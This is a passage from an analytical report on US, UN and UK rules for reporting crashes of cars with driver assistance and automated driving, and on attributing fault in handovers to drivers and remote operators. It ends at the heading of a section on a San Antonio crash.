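Regulation 171 separates reporting a crash from judging its cause. The initial notification may contain little more than the place, time and type of accident. The manufacturer must then investigate whether the system's operation was related to the crash, and tell the authority what it finds. If the system was probably one of the causes, the manufacturer must also describe any changes it intends to make to the design. The weakness is that the company that built the system makes the first judgement about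 cause.

For early warning, the longer window seems better. Including an irrelevant crash wastes a few hours of work, but a regulator may never learn of a relevant crash that falls outside the window. The main drawback of a long window is that people will treat the number of reports as the number of crashes that automation caused. A shorter window would reduce that error but not remove it, since a car hit from behind at a red light can have its system on at the moment of impact.

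Investigators can also look beyond the period that made a crash reportable. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a 2026 UN proposal for crash recorders to store a Level 2 system's driver-monitoring warnings from the 240 seconds before a collision. At 70 mph, that would cover the last 7.5 km of the journey.

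## What the US crash reports record and leave out

A company that learns of a reportable crash describes it to NHTSA on a standard web form, which has no field for cause or fault. California appears to have copied the federal columns for its own collision reports, including those for identifying numbers that NHTSA generates. The California DMV's *Collision Reporting Template* (2025) has fields for details such as the make of the car and dust storms, but a company can enter a cause only in the free-text narrative at the end.

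Causation affects which crashes must be reported. NHTSA counts a car as involved in a crash if it hits something, or if its steering, braking or acceleration contributes, or is alleged to contribute, to another vehicle's collision. Suppose a car with a Level 2 system brakes for no reason, and a van swerves round it and hits a wall, putting the van's driver in hospital. The carmaker may have to report the crash even though its car touched nothing, but the report has no column for whether the braking made the van swerve.

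### The fields that bear on responsibility

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) contains the definitions for the form that companies used until June 2025. Most of the fields that matter for responsibility are still on the current form.

The crash reports record the type of driver or operator. "Consumer" means a person using a system on the market who is not working for a manufacturer, and "in-vehicle" means anyone else in the car, such as a test driver. "Remote" means someone outside the car who is capable of driving it, taking over from the system or assisting it. "None" means that nobody was responsible for any part of the driving. These entries describe a person's position but not what the person did, so a consumer may have been alert or asleep. "Remote" is especially vague because it covers both a person who steers the car and one who only advises the system.

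The company also enters the type of automation, Level 2 or ADS. On the earlier form, this meant the highest type engaged at any time in the 30-second window. If a Level 3 system handed over to the driver 20 seconds before a crash and the driver then switched on a Level 2 system, the entry would be "ADS", even though the driver by then had a duty to watch the road. Levels 3, 4 and 5 share that entry, so readers cannot tell whether anyone in the car had to respond to a takeover request. NHTSA can ask for the exact level in a follow-up investigation. Companies have sometimes entered the wrong type, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct their reports.

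US crash reports have a new field for engagement status, which records whether the automated system was in use. Platform Aeronaut, a website that tracks automated vehicles, shows the entry "Verified Engaged" for crashes of Waymo's robotaxis in its listing *SGO Crash Reports*. That entry doesn't record who was steering or braking at the moment of impact.

The source field records how the company first heard of the crash, for example from a customer, the police, a journalist or data sent by the car. This helps readers judge a claim that a system was on. A driver who faces a lawsuit has a reason to say that the car was driving itself. Data from the car don't depend on the driver's account, but the company that built the system collects and interprets them.

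Readers are most likely to infer fault from the pre-crash movement field. The company chooses from a list that includes "stopped", "proceeding straight", "changing lanes" and "traveling wrong way", once for its own car and once for the "crash partner". The earlier definitions did not specify how long before the crash the movement had to occur, so a car that braked hard for no reason and came to rest might appear simply as "stopped". The reports also have only one set of columns for the crash partner, so when the Ford in Philadelphia pushed one stopped car into another, the second car could appear only in the narrative.

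Companies must also state whether the car was within its operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which its maker intends the system to work, such as certain roads or weather. The entry is "yes", "no" or "unknown", with any details in the narrative. Use outside the domain suggests a mistake by the driver, who may have used the system where the manual forbids it, or by the maker, which may have let the system run there. A "yes" can mislead because the maker defines the domain. A system that cannot detect stopped vehicles at motorway speed may be well within its domain when it hits one.

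In the narrative, the company describes what happened before, during and after the crash, and it can explain the causes if it wants to. The company is an interested party, and NHTSA's cost estimates allow time for legal review. *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) assumes that each report takes an engineer an hour and a lawyer and two managers 20 minutes each. A final group of boxes records what other evidence exists, such as video, a police report or data from the car's crash recorder, but not what that evidence shows. Investigators can use these boxes to decide where to look.

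The current form would record that a consumer driver with a Level 2 system engaged hit a stopped vehicle in a work zone in the Philadelphia crash, while going straight at about 72 mph, and that at least one person died. The form has no column for alcohol, phone use, warnings from the car, the driver-monitoring camera's readings, or whether the driver or the system braked. It also no longer includes the posted speed limit, which companies had to enter until June 2025, so readers cannot see that the car was speeding.

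### The 2025 amendment

NHTSA's third amendment to the order took effect on 16 June 2025. The agency wanted to reduce the work involved and focus on the kinds of report that had been most useful to its investigations.

| | Before the amendment | Since the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, or a vehicle strikes a vulnerable road user | Report within one day and update within ten | Report within five days |
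| Less serious ADS crash | Monthly report of every crash | Monthly report if damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the ADS car was the only vehicle or struck something |
| Several companies involved | Each company reports | One company reports, unless another has materially different information |
| New information after the first report | Update for anything material | Update for nine listed fields, and only for crashes on the five-day track |
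| Nothing to report that month | File a report saying so | No report |

For accidents with several responsible parties, the most important rule is the one that lets one company report for all of them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021) complained that under the old rule, a single crash of a car with a camera, a radar and processors from three suppliers could lead to four reports, one from each supplier and one from the carmaker. In NHTSA's experience, duplicates added little to its investigations and sometimes confused staff who didn't realise that two reports concerned the same crash.

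Cutting duplicate reports is reasonable, since four copies of the same account are no more useful than one. But the earlier form had a field for naming other companies that ought to be reporting the crash, and the current columns have room only for the company that files the report and the one that operates the vehicle. If the carmaker files, readers may never learn that another company made the radar.

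A supplier must still report a crash if it has materially different information, but each company decides for itself whether its information qualifies. A supplier has little reason to report that its radar missed a lorry, although failing to report can bring a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day. NHTSA can question suppliers itself, but people who rely on the public file may see only one company's account of a crash that involved four companies.

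Under NHTSA's update rules, most reports stay as the company first filed them. NHTSA expects companies to update about 9% of Level 2 reports and 4% of the ADS reports due within five days. A company must update a report when new information changes any of nine fields. These include the narrative and engagement status, but not the type of operator, the type of automation or the operating domain. New information about one of those three would probably change the narrative and so require an update anyway. NHTSA also asks companies to correct errors they discover, but they need not look for further details.

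The current order expires in April 2028, three years after it was issued. In late May 2026, NHTSA described its plan for a permanent regulation but had not yet proposed a rule.

### Counts without mileage

NHTSA expects 43 companies to file about 3,704 initial reports of Level 2 crashes a year, an estimate it has found consistent with the reports received since the amendment. It expects about 5,425 crashes a year involving automated driving systems (ADS), of which 2,810 are serious enough for a five-day report.

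Much of the difference between the two totals comes from the reporting rules, so the totals don't show that cars that drive themselves crash more often than cars with driver assistance. Companies must report many minor ADS crashes, but only the more serious Level 2 ones. Even the five-day reports are not quite comparable, because the need to tow a vehicle makes a crash reportable for ADS but not for Level 2.

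Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, so crash rates cannot be calculated from the reports alone. Suppose one company has 100 crashes in 50 million miles and another has ten in one million. The first has ten times as many crashes, but the second has five times the crash rate. The earlier form included the crashed car's odometer reading, but that would not have supplied the missing mileage, because it includes miles driven by hand and leaves out cars that did not crash.

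Several commenters wanted NHTSA to collect fleet mileage. NHTSA refused because the order is not designed to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons and because collecting mileage would add to the reporting burden. It can request mileage when it investigates a particular system. This approach makes sense for finding defects, but it leaves the public dependent on the companies' own statistics. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) objected to "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's safety data.

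Even if mileage were known, crash rates for Level 2 systems would be unreliable, because companies differ in how much they know about their cars' crashes. Some cars send crash data to their maker almost immediately. Others send little or nothing, so the maker may learn of a crash only if the owner complains, and may have no reason to report it unless the owner also mentions that the system was on. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with better data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. Robotaxi companies run their own fleets and usually have detailed records, so the ADS file is probably more complete than the Level 2 file.

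Ford's two fatal BlueCruise crashes show how a company can miss even a serious crash. Ford received data from its cars for evaluating the system, but the NTSB found that the programs collecting it were "never intended to serve L2 SGO requirements", meaning the Standing General Order's rules for Level 2 crashes, and that Ford had not designed them to send crash data, according to Consumer Reports. Ford took two weeks to hear of the San Antonio crash and a month to hear of the Philadelphia one. The five-day reporting deadline starts when a company hears of a crash, so a report can meet the deadline and still arrive weeks after the crash. Both crashes attracted outside attention, and a crash that sent one person to hospital and never made the news would be much easier to miss.

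The reports NHTSA receives are unverified first accounts. Some commenters asked for independent verification. NHTSA replied that this would delay information it needs while the evidence is fresh, and that it compares the reports with police records, news coverage and consumer complaints. It expects a quarter of the reports to need a closer look, which would take about two hours each. That may be enough time to decide whether to investigate, but it is rarely enough to settle who was at fault. NHTSA also warns that its totals may count a crash twice when it cannot match two companies' reports.

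### Redacted narratives

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential as business information: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operating domain, and the narrative. These fields matter more than most of the others for working out responsibility. If a company claims confidentiality for all three, the public still learns the car's speed and where it was damaged, but not the company's explanation of what went wrong.

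When a company properly claims that information in a crash report is confidential, NHTSA withholds it until the agency's chief counsel rules on the claim. A redacted narrative therefore doesn't mean that anyone at NHTSA has agreed it contains a trade secret. NHTSA tells companies to mark only the specific words they consider confidential, but a company can mark the whole narrative and wait for a ruling.

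Tesla used to withhold the narratives of its robotaxi crashes as confidential. Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles, repeatedly complained that readers could not distinguish minor bumps caused by other drivers from serious failures of Tesla's system. In May 2026 Tesla refiled its older reports without the confidentiality claims. The refiled reports cover 17 incidents between July 2025 and March 2026, all with the ADS engaged and a safety monitor in the car. Only the narratives have room to describe what the software did in each case and how the monitor responded.

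The reversal weakens the argument that all crash narratives need protection, since Tesla was able to publish all of these. Some narratives may still contain real secrets about how a system works, but Tesla decided for itself when to withhold and release them. The refiled reports also cover only robotaxis, not the much larger number of Teslas whose owners use Level 2 systems.

### Reading fault from movement

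Researchers can sort the crashes without the narratives, using movement, speed and points of contact. Wiacek (2026) sorted 1,493 ADS crashes this way in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*. Espeland (2026), also at NHTSA, describes the method for an analysis of the same number of crashes, covering July 2021 to June 2025. A team of analysts from several disciplines reviewed the data for each crash and determined the crash type and how the vehicles had been moving. Espeland reports descriptive statistics and makes no claims about safety.

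Vehicle movement and crash type do not establish fault. Platform Aeronaut lists two Waymo crashes from August 2025, in Phoenix and San Francisco, in which the car's speed was 0 mph and the ADS was engaged. Someone may simply have driven into a stationary car, or the car may have contributed by stopping abruptly in a live lane or where it blocked the view of others. NHTSA accepts that automated technology can contribute to a crash while the vehicle is stationary. A researcher who classes every stationary car as blameless therefore assumes, without checking, that the robotaxi's behaviour played no part.

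The 2025 amendment makes such classifications harder to compare over time. A company no longer has to report a crash in which another vehicle hits its ADS car and causes less than $1,000 of damage, provided the crash does not meet any of the criteria for a five-day report. The company must still report the crash if its ADS car hits the other vehicle. NHTSA chose this rule to filter out many of the cases in which somebody hits a stationary ADS car.

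Suppose a fleet has 200 crashes a year, half of them causing less than $1,000 of damage. In each half, the ADS car strikes something in 40 crashes, and another vehicle strikes the ADS car in 60. Before the amendment, the company would have reported all 200, and the ADS car would have done the striking in 40% of them. Now the company leaves out the 60 crashes with less than $1,000 of damage in which another vehicle struck the ADS car. That leaves 140 reported crashes, and the ADS car did the striking in 57% of them. A reader who treated striking as a sign of fault would think the fleet's driving had become much worse, although it had not changed.

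Whether a crash exceeds the $1,000 limit also depends on the price of parts. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that a small bump to a modern vehicle, especially one with ADS sensors, can easily cost more than that. Two otherwise identical collisions may therefore fall on different sides of the limit because one car has a more expensive sensor.

NHTSA has judged fault in crashes involving automation during a defect investigation, but its Autopilot review still left about one crash in seven undecided. Researchers who have only the public columns of the crash data will probably leave a larger share undecided.

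The file also omits crashes that people or machines prevented. NHTSA declined to collect near misses and successful interventions by automation because reporting them would have meant extra work for companies. If a driver catches a system's mistake nine times and misses the tenth, only the tenth can appear. A driver's failures to intervene are therefore much easier to find in the data than the times the driver corrected the system's mistakes. Likewise, a system's failures are much easier to find than the times it rescued an inattentive driver.

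### What companies should have to report

Carmakers use some of these weaknesses to argue for a smaller reporting programme. In its May 2026 comments, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation says the data are of limited use for analysis and inadequate for sound policy because they lack numbers of vehicles or miles. It adds that NHTSA has never assessed whether the safety benefit justifies the cost. It also thinks NHTSA's estimate of 3,704 Level 2 reports is too low and leaves out most of the work involved. Between 2018 and 2022, manufacturers submitted an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year under older reporting rules. The Alliance cites this figure to show how much material a company may have to check, though not all of the claims and notices involved driver assistance.

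The Alliance is right that the data cannot support comparisons between companies. That is a reason to collect mileage, which the Alliance does not ask for. Even without mileage, NHTSA can notice several similar crashes and open an investigation. It says that Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations, which is evidence of some benefit, but it has not estimated the value of that benefit to compare with the cost.

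As part of its case against Level 2 reporting, the Alliance argues that a system which requires the driver to pay attention and remain in control "should not have any required reporting". But that requirement only describes what the driver is supposed to do. Regulators need to know about crashes in which drivers stopped paying attention, because the system's design may have encouraged it. Ending Level 2 reporting would assume that the driver is always responsible and remove much of the evidence about whether the design contributed.

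The Alliance replies that NHTSA would still have owners' complaints and the reports that manufacturers file under the older rules. But those reports are a poor substitute. NHTSA explains that they do not identify vehicles with Level 2 systems or ADS, that companies file them only quarterly, and that they include a death only if someone has already made a claim or alleged a defect. A regulator looking for problems with a new driver-assistance system would get the reports late and could not tell from them which vehicles had the system.

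Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, wants NHTSA to extend the order and close two gaps in it. It argues that the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential". It also wants any manufacturer technically able to receive data from its cars, or to monitor their performance, to be required to identify and report crashes. A company can now avoid filing reports by not collecting crash data, even while it collects other data to improve its product.

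NHTSA made neither change. It says that federal law limits what it can publish, and that it will keep reviewing the information companies claim as confidential. It kept its definition of notice, which already covers information from any source and in any form. That does not address Consumer Reports' complaint, which is about information a company could have received but chose not to. Consumer Reports has the better argument here, because the current rule gives companies a reason to know less. Under its proposal, though, companies might have to collect more data from privately owned cars, and Consumer Reports does not discuss drivers' privacy in its letter. The number of reports would also jump, which readers could easily mistake for a decline in safety.

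The carmakers' best argument is about procedure. NHTSA imposed the order in 2021 by serving it on named companies, when a little over a quarter of new vehicles had Level 2 features. The Alliance expects the order to cover the overwhelming majority of new vehicles soon, and argues that a programme of that size should go through formal rulemaking, with public notice and comment. NHTSA's plan for a permanent regulation would meet that objection and let both sides argue again about mileage, confidentiality and what a company ought to know about its own cars.

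## Handovers to drivers and remote operators

A handover takes several seconds, and either the car or the person can fail during that time. US crash reports have no field for whether the car asked its driver to take over or how long the driver had to respond, though these facts often determine whether the driver, the manufacturer or neither breached a duty.

### From detection to control

In a handover to a driver, the system detects that it is reaching a limit, such as a closed lane or a failing sensor, and issues a takeover request. Control changes only after the driver notices the request, works out what is happening around the car, and acts, usually by steering or braking.

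| Step | What can go wrong with the machine | What can go wrong with the person |
|---|---|---|
| The system detects a limit | It misses the stopped lorry or the closed lane | The person has switched the system on where it is not meant to work |
| It issues a takeover request | The request comes too late | The person has tampered with the equipment |
| The person notices | The signal is faint or sounds like a routine chime | The person is asleep or has left the seat |
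| The person works out what is happening | The display gives no hint of where the hazard is | The person looks ahead and misses a car alongside |
| The person acts | The system treats a deliberate push on the wheel as an accident | The person brakes too hard or steers the wrong way |
| Control changes | The system stops steering but keeps controlling the speed | The person thinks the car is still steering |

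Not everything in the right-hand column is a fault. Someone who was legally watching a film, then looks up and fails to notice a car alongside, has made a mistake but may not have breached a duty. If the system never detects the lorry, the driver has no takeover request to respond to, although a Level 2 driver is supposed to take over without one.

Failures at different steps can combine to cause a crash. Suppose a driver needs four seconds of manual driving to steer safely round a stopped lorry. The car issues a takeover request seven seconds before it would reach the lorry, and the driver takes four seconds to respond, which leaves three. A request one second earlier or a response one second faster would have prevented the crash, so the late request and the slow response are both but-for causes. If the record shows only that the driver took control three seconds before impact, readers will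 probably blame the driver alone.

### How quickly people respond

Most estimates of takeover time go back to a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, who combined the results of 129 studies. According to *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), which reuses their data, the studies measured takeover time from the takeover request, or from an event on the road that could prompt a takeover, until the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button. The data consist of 519 average times, one for each condition tested, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

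The systematic review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reports the same range, with an average of 2.72 seconds. The two ranges match to the hundredth of a second, so the review probably draws largely on the same experiments and adds little independent support.

An average takeover time of 2.7 seconds can hide some very slow drivers, since it could come from nine people who respond in 1.7 seconds and a tenth who takes 12. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton, who found takeover times between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when there was no emergency. A minority of drivers were much slower than the rest, and Eriksson and Stanton argued that researchers should report the whole distribution of times. Some of the slowest drivers may have been in no hurry, so the study does not show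 that anyone would need 25 seconds in an emergency, but it does show that a manufacturer should not design for the average driver.

Zhang and colleagues found that takeover time depends on how much time the driver has, what else the driver is doing, how urgent the situation is, and whether the request is a sound, a light or a vibration. The 2025 review also lists the driver's age and the density of traffic. A manufacturer chooses the signal and can decide what drivers may do on the car's own screen, so it can foresee and reduce some of the delay. A slow response may therefore be partly the result of the design, which matters when attributing fault.

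Much of this research uses driving simulators, where researchers can control when the request comes and the traffic around the car. But people in a simulator know that nobody can get hurt, and they probably expect something to happen. The 2026 study covers takeovers in everyday driving, where researchers don't stage the hazards.

A fast takeover may not be a safe one, because takeover time is measured to the driver's first action, which can come before the driver understands the scene. If one driver grabs the wheel after 1.5 seconds and swerves into a motorcycle, while another takes four seconds, checks the mirrors and slows down smoothly, the first has the better takeover time. The 2026 study cites earlier experiments by Zeeb and colleagues, which found that how well drivers take over also depends on how much they have to look at and think about, and how well they understand the situation.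 Researchers therefore also measure what happens afterwards, such as how hard the driver steers and brakes and how much room the car leaves around an obstacle.

### Ten seconds in the UN rules

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the best-known legal minimum for a handover. It sets conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems for motorways and similar roads and can now operate at up to 130 km/h (81 mph). The regulation came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations treaty records, 2020).

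The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The car must issue one as soon as it detects an unexpected problem, such as roadworks or missing lane markings. Within four seconds it must escalate the warning, adding a vibration or similar signal if the car is moving. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which usually means slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. The car must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, unless the system or the car has a severe failure.

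The car may reach a hazard before those ten seconds are up. At 70 mph, the regulation requires the car to detect objects at least about 115 m ahead, a distance it covers in 3.7 seconds. If it first detects a lorry at that range, the driver cannot have ten seconds to respond, so the car must be able to stop by itself. For something the car knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough to wait ten seconds and then stop before reaching it. At 70 mph, with braking at the normal limit of 4 metres per second squared, it must do so at least 435 m ahead. The ten-second rule is safe only if the car keeps driving competently while it waits for the driver.

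The regulation also lets a driver end the system's control during the countdown by taking hold of the wheel, provided the system confirms that the driver is attentive. But the regulation allows gaze or head direction alone to count as attention, and that kind of signal misled the monitor in the Philadelphia crash. A driver who is already holding the wheel can also end the system's control by braking, with no check on attention. Once the lane-keeping system is off, the regulation bars the car from automatically switching to a lesser form of continuous steering or speed control, which reduces the risk that the driver thinks the car is still driving.

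The regulation requires the car to log each time the system switches on or off, each transition demand and the reason for it, any suppression of the driver's input, and any emergency manoeuvre. This is its most useful requirement for investigators, since it gives them something close to a timeline of control. The times are accurate to within a second, and the log must preserve the order of events. The reasons matter because pressing the accelerator or brake can trigger a transition demand, and someone who saw only the demand might wrongly conclude that the system had reached its limits. The log does not record whether the driver understood the road ahead, so investigators would still need camera footage or the driver's account.

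### The user-in-charge

Regulation 157 governs how the car must behave but does not determine who commits an offence if it crashes. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals with both. Its Part 2, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, creates the role of "user-in-charge": a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it, while an authorised self-driving feature is on. A user-in-charge generally does not commit an offence as a result of how the car drives.

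The Department for Transport's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), explains that the user-in-charge must still be awake, in the driving seat, licensed and within the drink and drug limits. They need not watch the road and may use the car's built-in screen, which switches off when a transition demand arrives. Holding a mobile phone remains illegal, although an absorbing film on the built-in screen might slow a driver's response just as much.

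The Act requires the government to make rules designed to give people long enough to prepare and take control. During this "transition period" the car must keep driving safely and legally, and it must respond safely if nobody takes over. The Act sets no minimum length for the period. The Department calls ten seconds the "de facto international benchmark" but has asked whether Britain should set its own figure. The UN's draft regulation for automated driving systems in general also sets no minimum, and leaves each manufacturer to justify the time it allows.

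Suppose a car travelling at 70 mph issues a transition demand with a ten-second period, then hits a van. Whether the Act protects the person from a charge over the driving depends on when they took over and how they drove.

| What happens | Does the Act protect the person? |
|---|---|
| The person does nothing, and the car hits the van in the sixth second | Yes, because the person is still the user-in-charge |
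| The person takes over in the fourth second, but the car is already so close that no careful driver could avoid the van | Yes, because the collision results from what the car did earlier |
| The person takes over in the fourth second, with plenty of room, and swerves into the van | No, because the person's own driving fell below the required standard |
| The person never responds, and the car hits the van in the twelfth second | No, unless the car failed to meet the requirement to cope safely when nobody takes over |

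The difficult crashes fall between the second and third rows. The person must drive as well as could reasonably be expected of "a careful and competent driver in the circumstances". If those circumstances include having legally watched a film four seconds earlier, a court should allow for the time people need to understand a scene. Otherwise, it would judge the person as if they had been watching the road all along. The first reading seems fairer, because the Act permits the person to stop watching, and research on takeovers gives courts some idea of how much time to allow.

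The rules also give drivers a legal reason to wait, though few people would think about liability when a crash is imminent. A driver who does nothing in the first ten seconds has clear protection, while one who steps in early to prevent a crash may have to defend their driving.

A further problem arises if the person takes over in the ninth second and hits the van in the eleventh. The Act does not protect the driver for anything that happens after the transition period ends, except when nobody takes over and the car fails to cope. Read literally, this could leave a careful driver unprotected even though the car caused the danger. Prosecutors would still have to prove the offence, and a careful driver would not be guilty of careless driving, so the gap matters most for offences that do not require carelessness, such as speeding. A court might also decide that the period ends as soon as the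 driver takes control.

Timing matters even more because the person who claims the protection must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the relevant time and, in most cases, that the transition period had not ended. A log like the one in Regulation 157 could settle most cases, but its times can be off by a second, which might decide a case where the crash happened near the end of the countdown.

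None of this applies in practice yet. The section defining the user-in-charge was not in force when the Act became law. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the law firm CMS expects full implementation, including the vehicle authorisation system, in the second half of 2027. The government published draft safety principles in June 2026 in its consultation *Automated vehicles*, and TransportXtra's *Self driving technology framework consultation launched* reported that another consultation, on the drafted framework, would follow in the second half of 2026. The Act's restrictions on marketing will take effect sooner, on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*. They appear to be meant to stop companies from selling driver assistance as self-driving.

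### Remote drivers

A system can also hand over to someone outside the car. A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates, while a remote assistant only advises the system, which continues to drive. A remote driver cannot be a user-in-charge under the British Act, because a user-in-charge has to be in the vehicle. For journeys that need no user-in-charge, the Act relies on a licensed operator to oversee the vehicle.

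Tesla robotaxis have crashed at low speed after remote operators took control. According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*, a robotaxi in July 2025 would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for help. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote operator drove into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph. Both crashes happened in Austin, Texas, with no passengers on board, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

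In May 2026, a Tesla in Houston stopped on a dead-end road and needed help getting out. With a remote operator involved, it went onto a grassy slope and hit what Tesla described as a "hidden tree stump" at 2 mph, damaging property but injuring nobody. Tesla entered the operator type as "Remote (Commercial / Test)", which Electrek says it had not done in any earlier report. Its other reports either left the field blank or listed someone in the vehicle. A researcher relying on that field would have missed the remote operators' involvement in the crashes with a fence and a barricade, which only the narratives mentioned.

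More such crashes have happened since. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the blogger Motorhead (2026) counted five in the data available in late November, two of which lacked the remote entry. Those two are presumably the fence and barricade crashes. If so, Tesla has used the entry consistently since Houston. In four of the five, the robotaxi had stopped or could not proceed before the remote operator took control.

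Tesla reported the system as "verified engaged" in all five crashes, although Motorhead reads the narratives as saying that a person was driving. Both can be true, because the order's 30-second window would cover a crash in which a remote driver took over 20 seconds earlier. The Houston narrative is harder to interpret because Tesla wrote that the system "was being supported remotely" and called the person a "remote assistance operator", which sounds like an advisory role, but also described that person as recovering the vehicle, as a driver would. Only a control timeline could establish who was steering in that crash.

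If a Tesla robotaxi gets stuck and a remote operator then drives it into a fence, the software's failure and the operator's steering are both but-for causes of the crash. Tesla supplies the software and runs the remote service, so dividing blame between the software and the operator makes little difference to someone claiming against the company. It matters more to the operator, who may have been doing a difficult job with poor equipment. Electrek points out that remote drivers face mobile network delays, a limited view and no physical feel for the car. They also did not see the scene develop, which makes it harder to understand the situation and act in time.

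Electrek also observes that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, but the reports leave out interventions that went well. Tesla does not disclose how often its remote operators step in, so nobody outside the company can calculate what share of those interventions end in a crash.

### Remote advisers

Waymo, Tesla's main competitor, told Senator Markey in a February 2026 letter that it "has not used remote driving". Its remote agents give guidance that the car can accept or reject. According to Electrek, the letter describes one exception, in which specially trained staff can make a stuck vehicle creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get out of a travel lane. Waymo said it had never used this outside training. In more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, Motorhead found no case of remote driving at the time of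 the crash. That fits Waymo's account, though the reports come from the companies themselves.

Remote staff can also help after a crash. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car braked but hit a student, who reported minor injuries. A remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, the NTSB reported, but these actions played no part in causing the crash.

Remote advice can also contribute to dangerous driving without any change of control. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped on 12 January 2026 for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote agent in Novi, Michigan. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other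 vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo car, and nobody was hurt.

The agent was wrong, and the car would probably have stayed where it was if the answer had been "Yes", so the agent's answer was probably a cause under the but-for test. But the car's design let a single answer from someone in another state send it past a stopped bus. The car can reject advice, but that may be little protection in such cases, because it asks for help when it is unsure. Waymo could require a second opinion, or have the car wait while the stop arms are out, whatever the agent says.

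NHTSA's crash reports would not include this incident, because there was no crash. Even a control timeline could miss what the agent did, since the automated system was driving throughout. To show the agent's part, the timeline would also have to include the question, the answer and what the agent could see on the screen.

The NTSB's account, released on 3 March, was preliminary, and the agency had not yet determined a probable cause. Two days later, a trade magazine ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The NTSB had reported the agent's mistake but had not decided how much it mattered compared with the software, the wording of the question or Waymo's procedures.

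There are reasons to look beyond one agent when attributing fault. According to School Bus Fleet, Austin's school district had reported at least 19 violations by Waymo cars around school buses, and a Senate investigation had raised concerns about companies' use of remote assistance. Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software in December 2025, a month before the January incident. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes a further case on 25 March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

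## Supervised driving and the wording of probable cause

The driver of a car with a Level 2 system has to notice without being prompted that the system has missed something, and then take over at once. The NTSB has investigated several crashes in which the driver did neither. Each time it had to cover the driver, the car's design and sometimes a regulator in one statement of probable cause, and it has not always ranked them the same way.

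### Why drivers stop watching

Supervising a machine that rarely fails is hard, partly because so little happens. In *Taking Prevalence Effects on the Road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed people very brief views of driving scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard. Viewers missed 57% of the hazards, even though they were sudden and obvious. In an earlier experiment, in which half the scenes contained a hazard, viewers answered correctly about 80% of the time after seeing less than half a second of footage. These experiments used clips in a laboratory rather than real driving, but a Level 2 driver who glances up from a screen on a quiet road is in a similar position.

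Trust also grows with success, since a driver whose car has handled the same straight road a hundred times has good evidence that it will do so again. The NTSB argues that reading about a system's limits in the manual is therefore only a first step, because drivers revise their understanding of the system as they use it. Better technology can also make drivers less attentive. Reagan and colleagues (2025) found that drivers did considerably more non-driving tasks with a later system that could steer for longer without a break than with earlier systems from the same maker. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) found that drivers stay more engaged when they share the steering with a system that holds its lane less precisely, since they can feel that their steering is needed.

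In a 2024 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their Level 2 system as self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer. Buyers of different makes may already differ, but a gap that wide suggests design and marketing matter too.

Manufacturers monitor drivers to try to keep them watching the road. Many early systems checked only whether the driver was applying force to the steering wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) describes how little this achieved in the case of Joshua Brown, who died near Williston, Florida, in 2016 when his Tesla hit a lorry turning across its path. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in total. The NTSB also pointed out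 that a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

Drivers also learn to work around monitors. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Homendy describes a 2024 study by the IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which drivers learned the sequence of warnings and used gaps in it to do other things. Homendy avoids using the lane-centring in her own car because "I will get distracted".

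A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is a better monitor than a sensor in the steering wheel. Ford's BlueCruise had such a camera, but the two fatal crashes of 2024 exposed two different weaknesses in it.

### San Antonio

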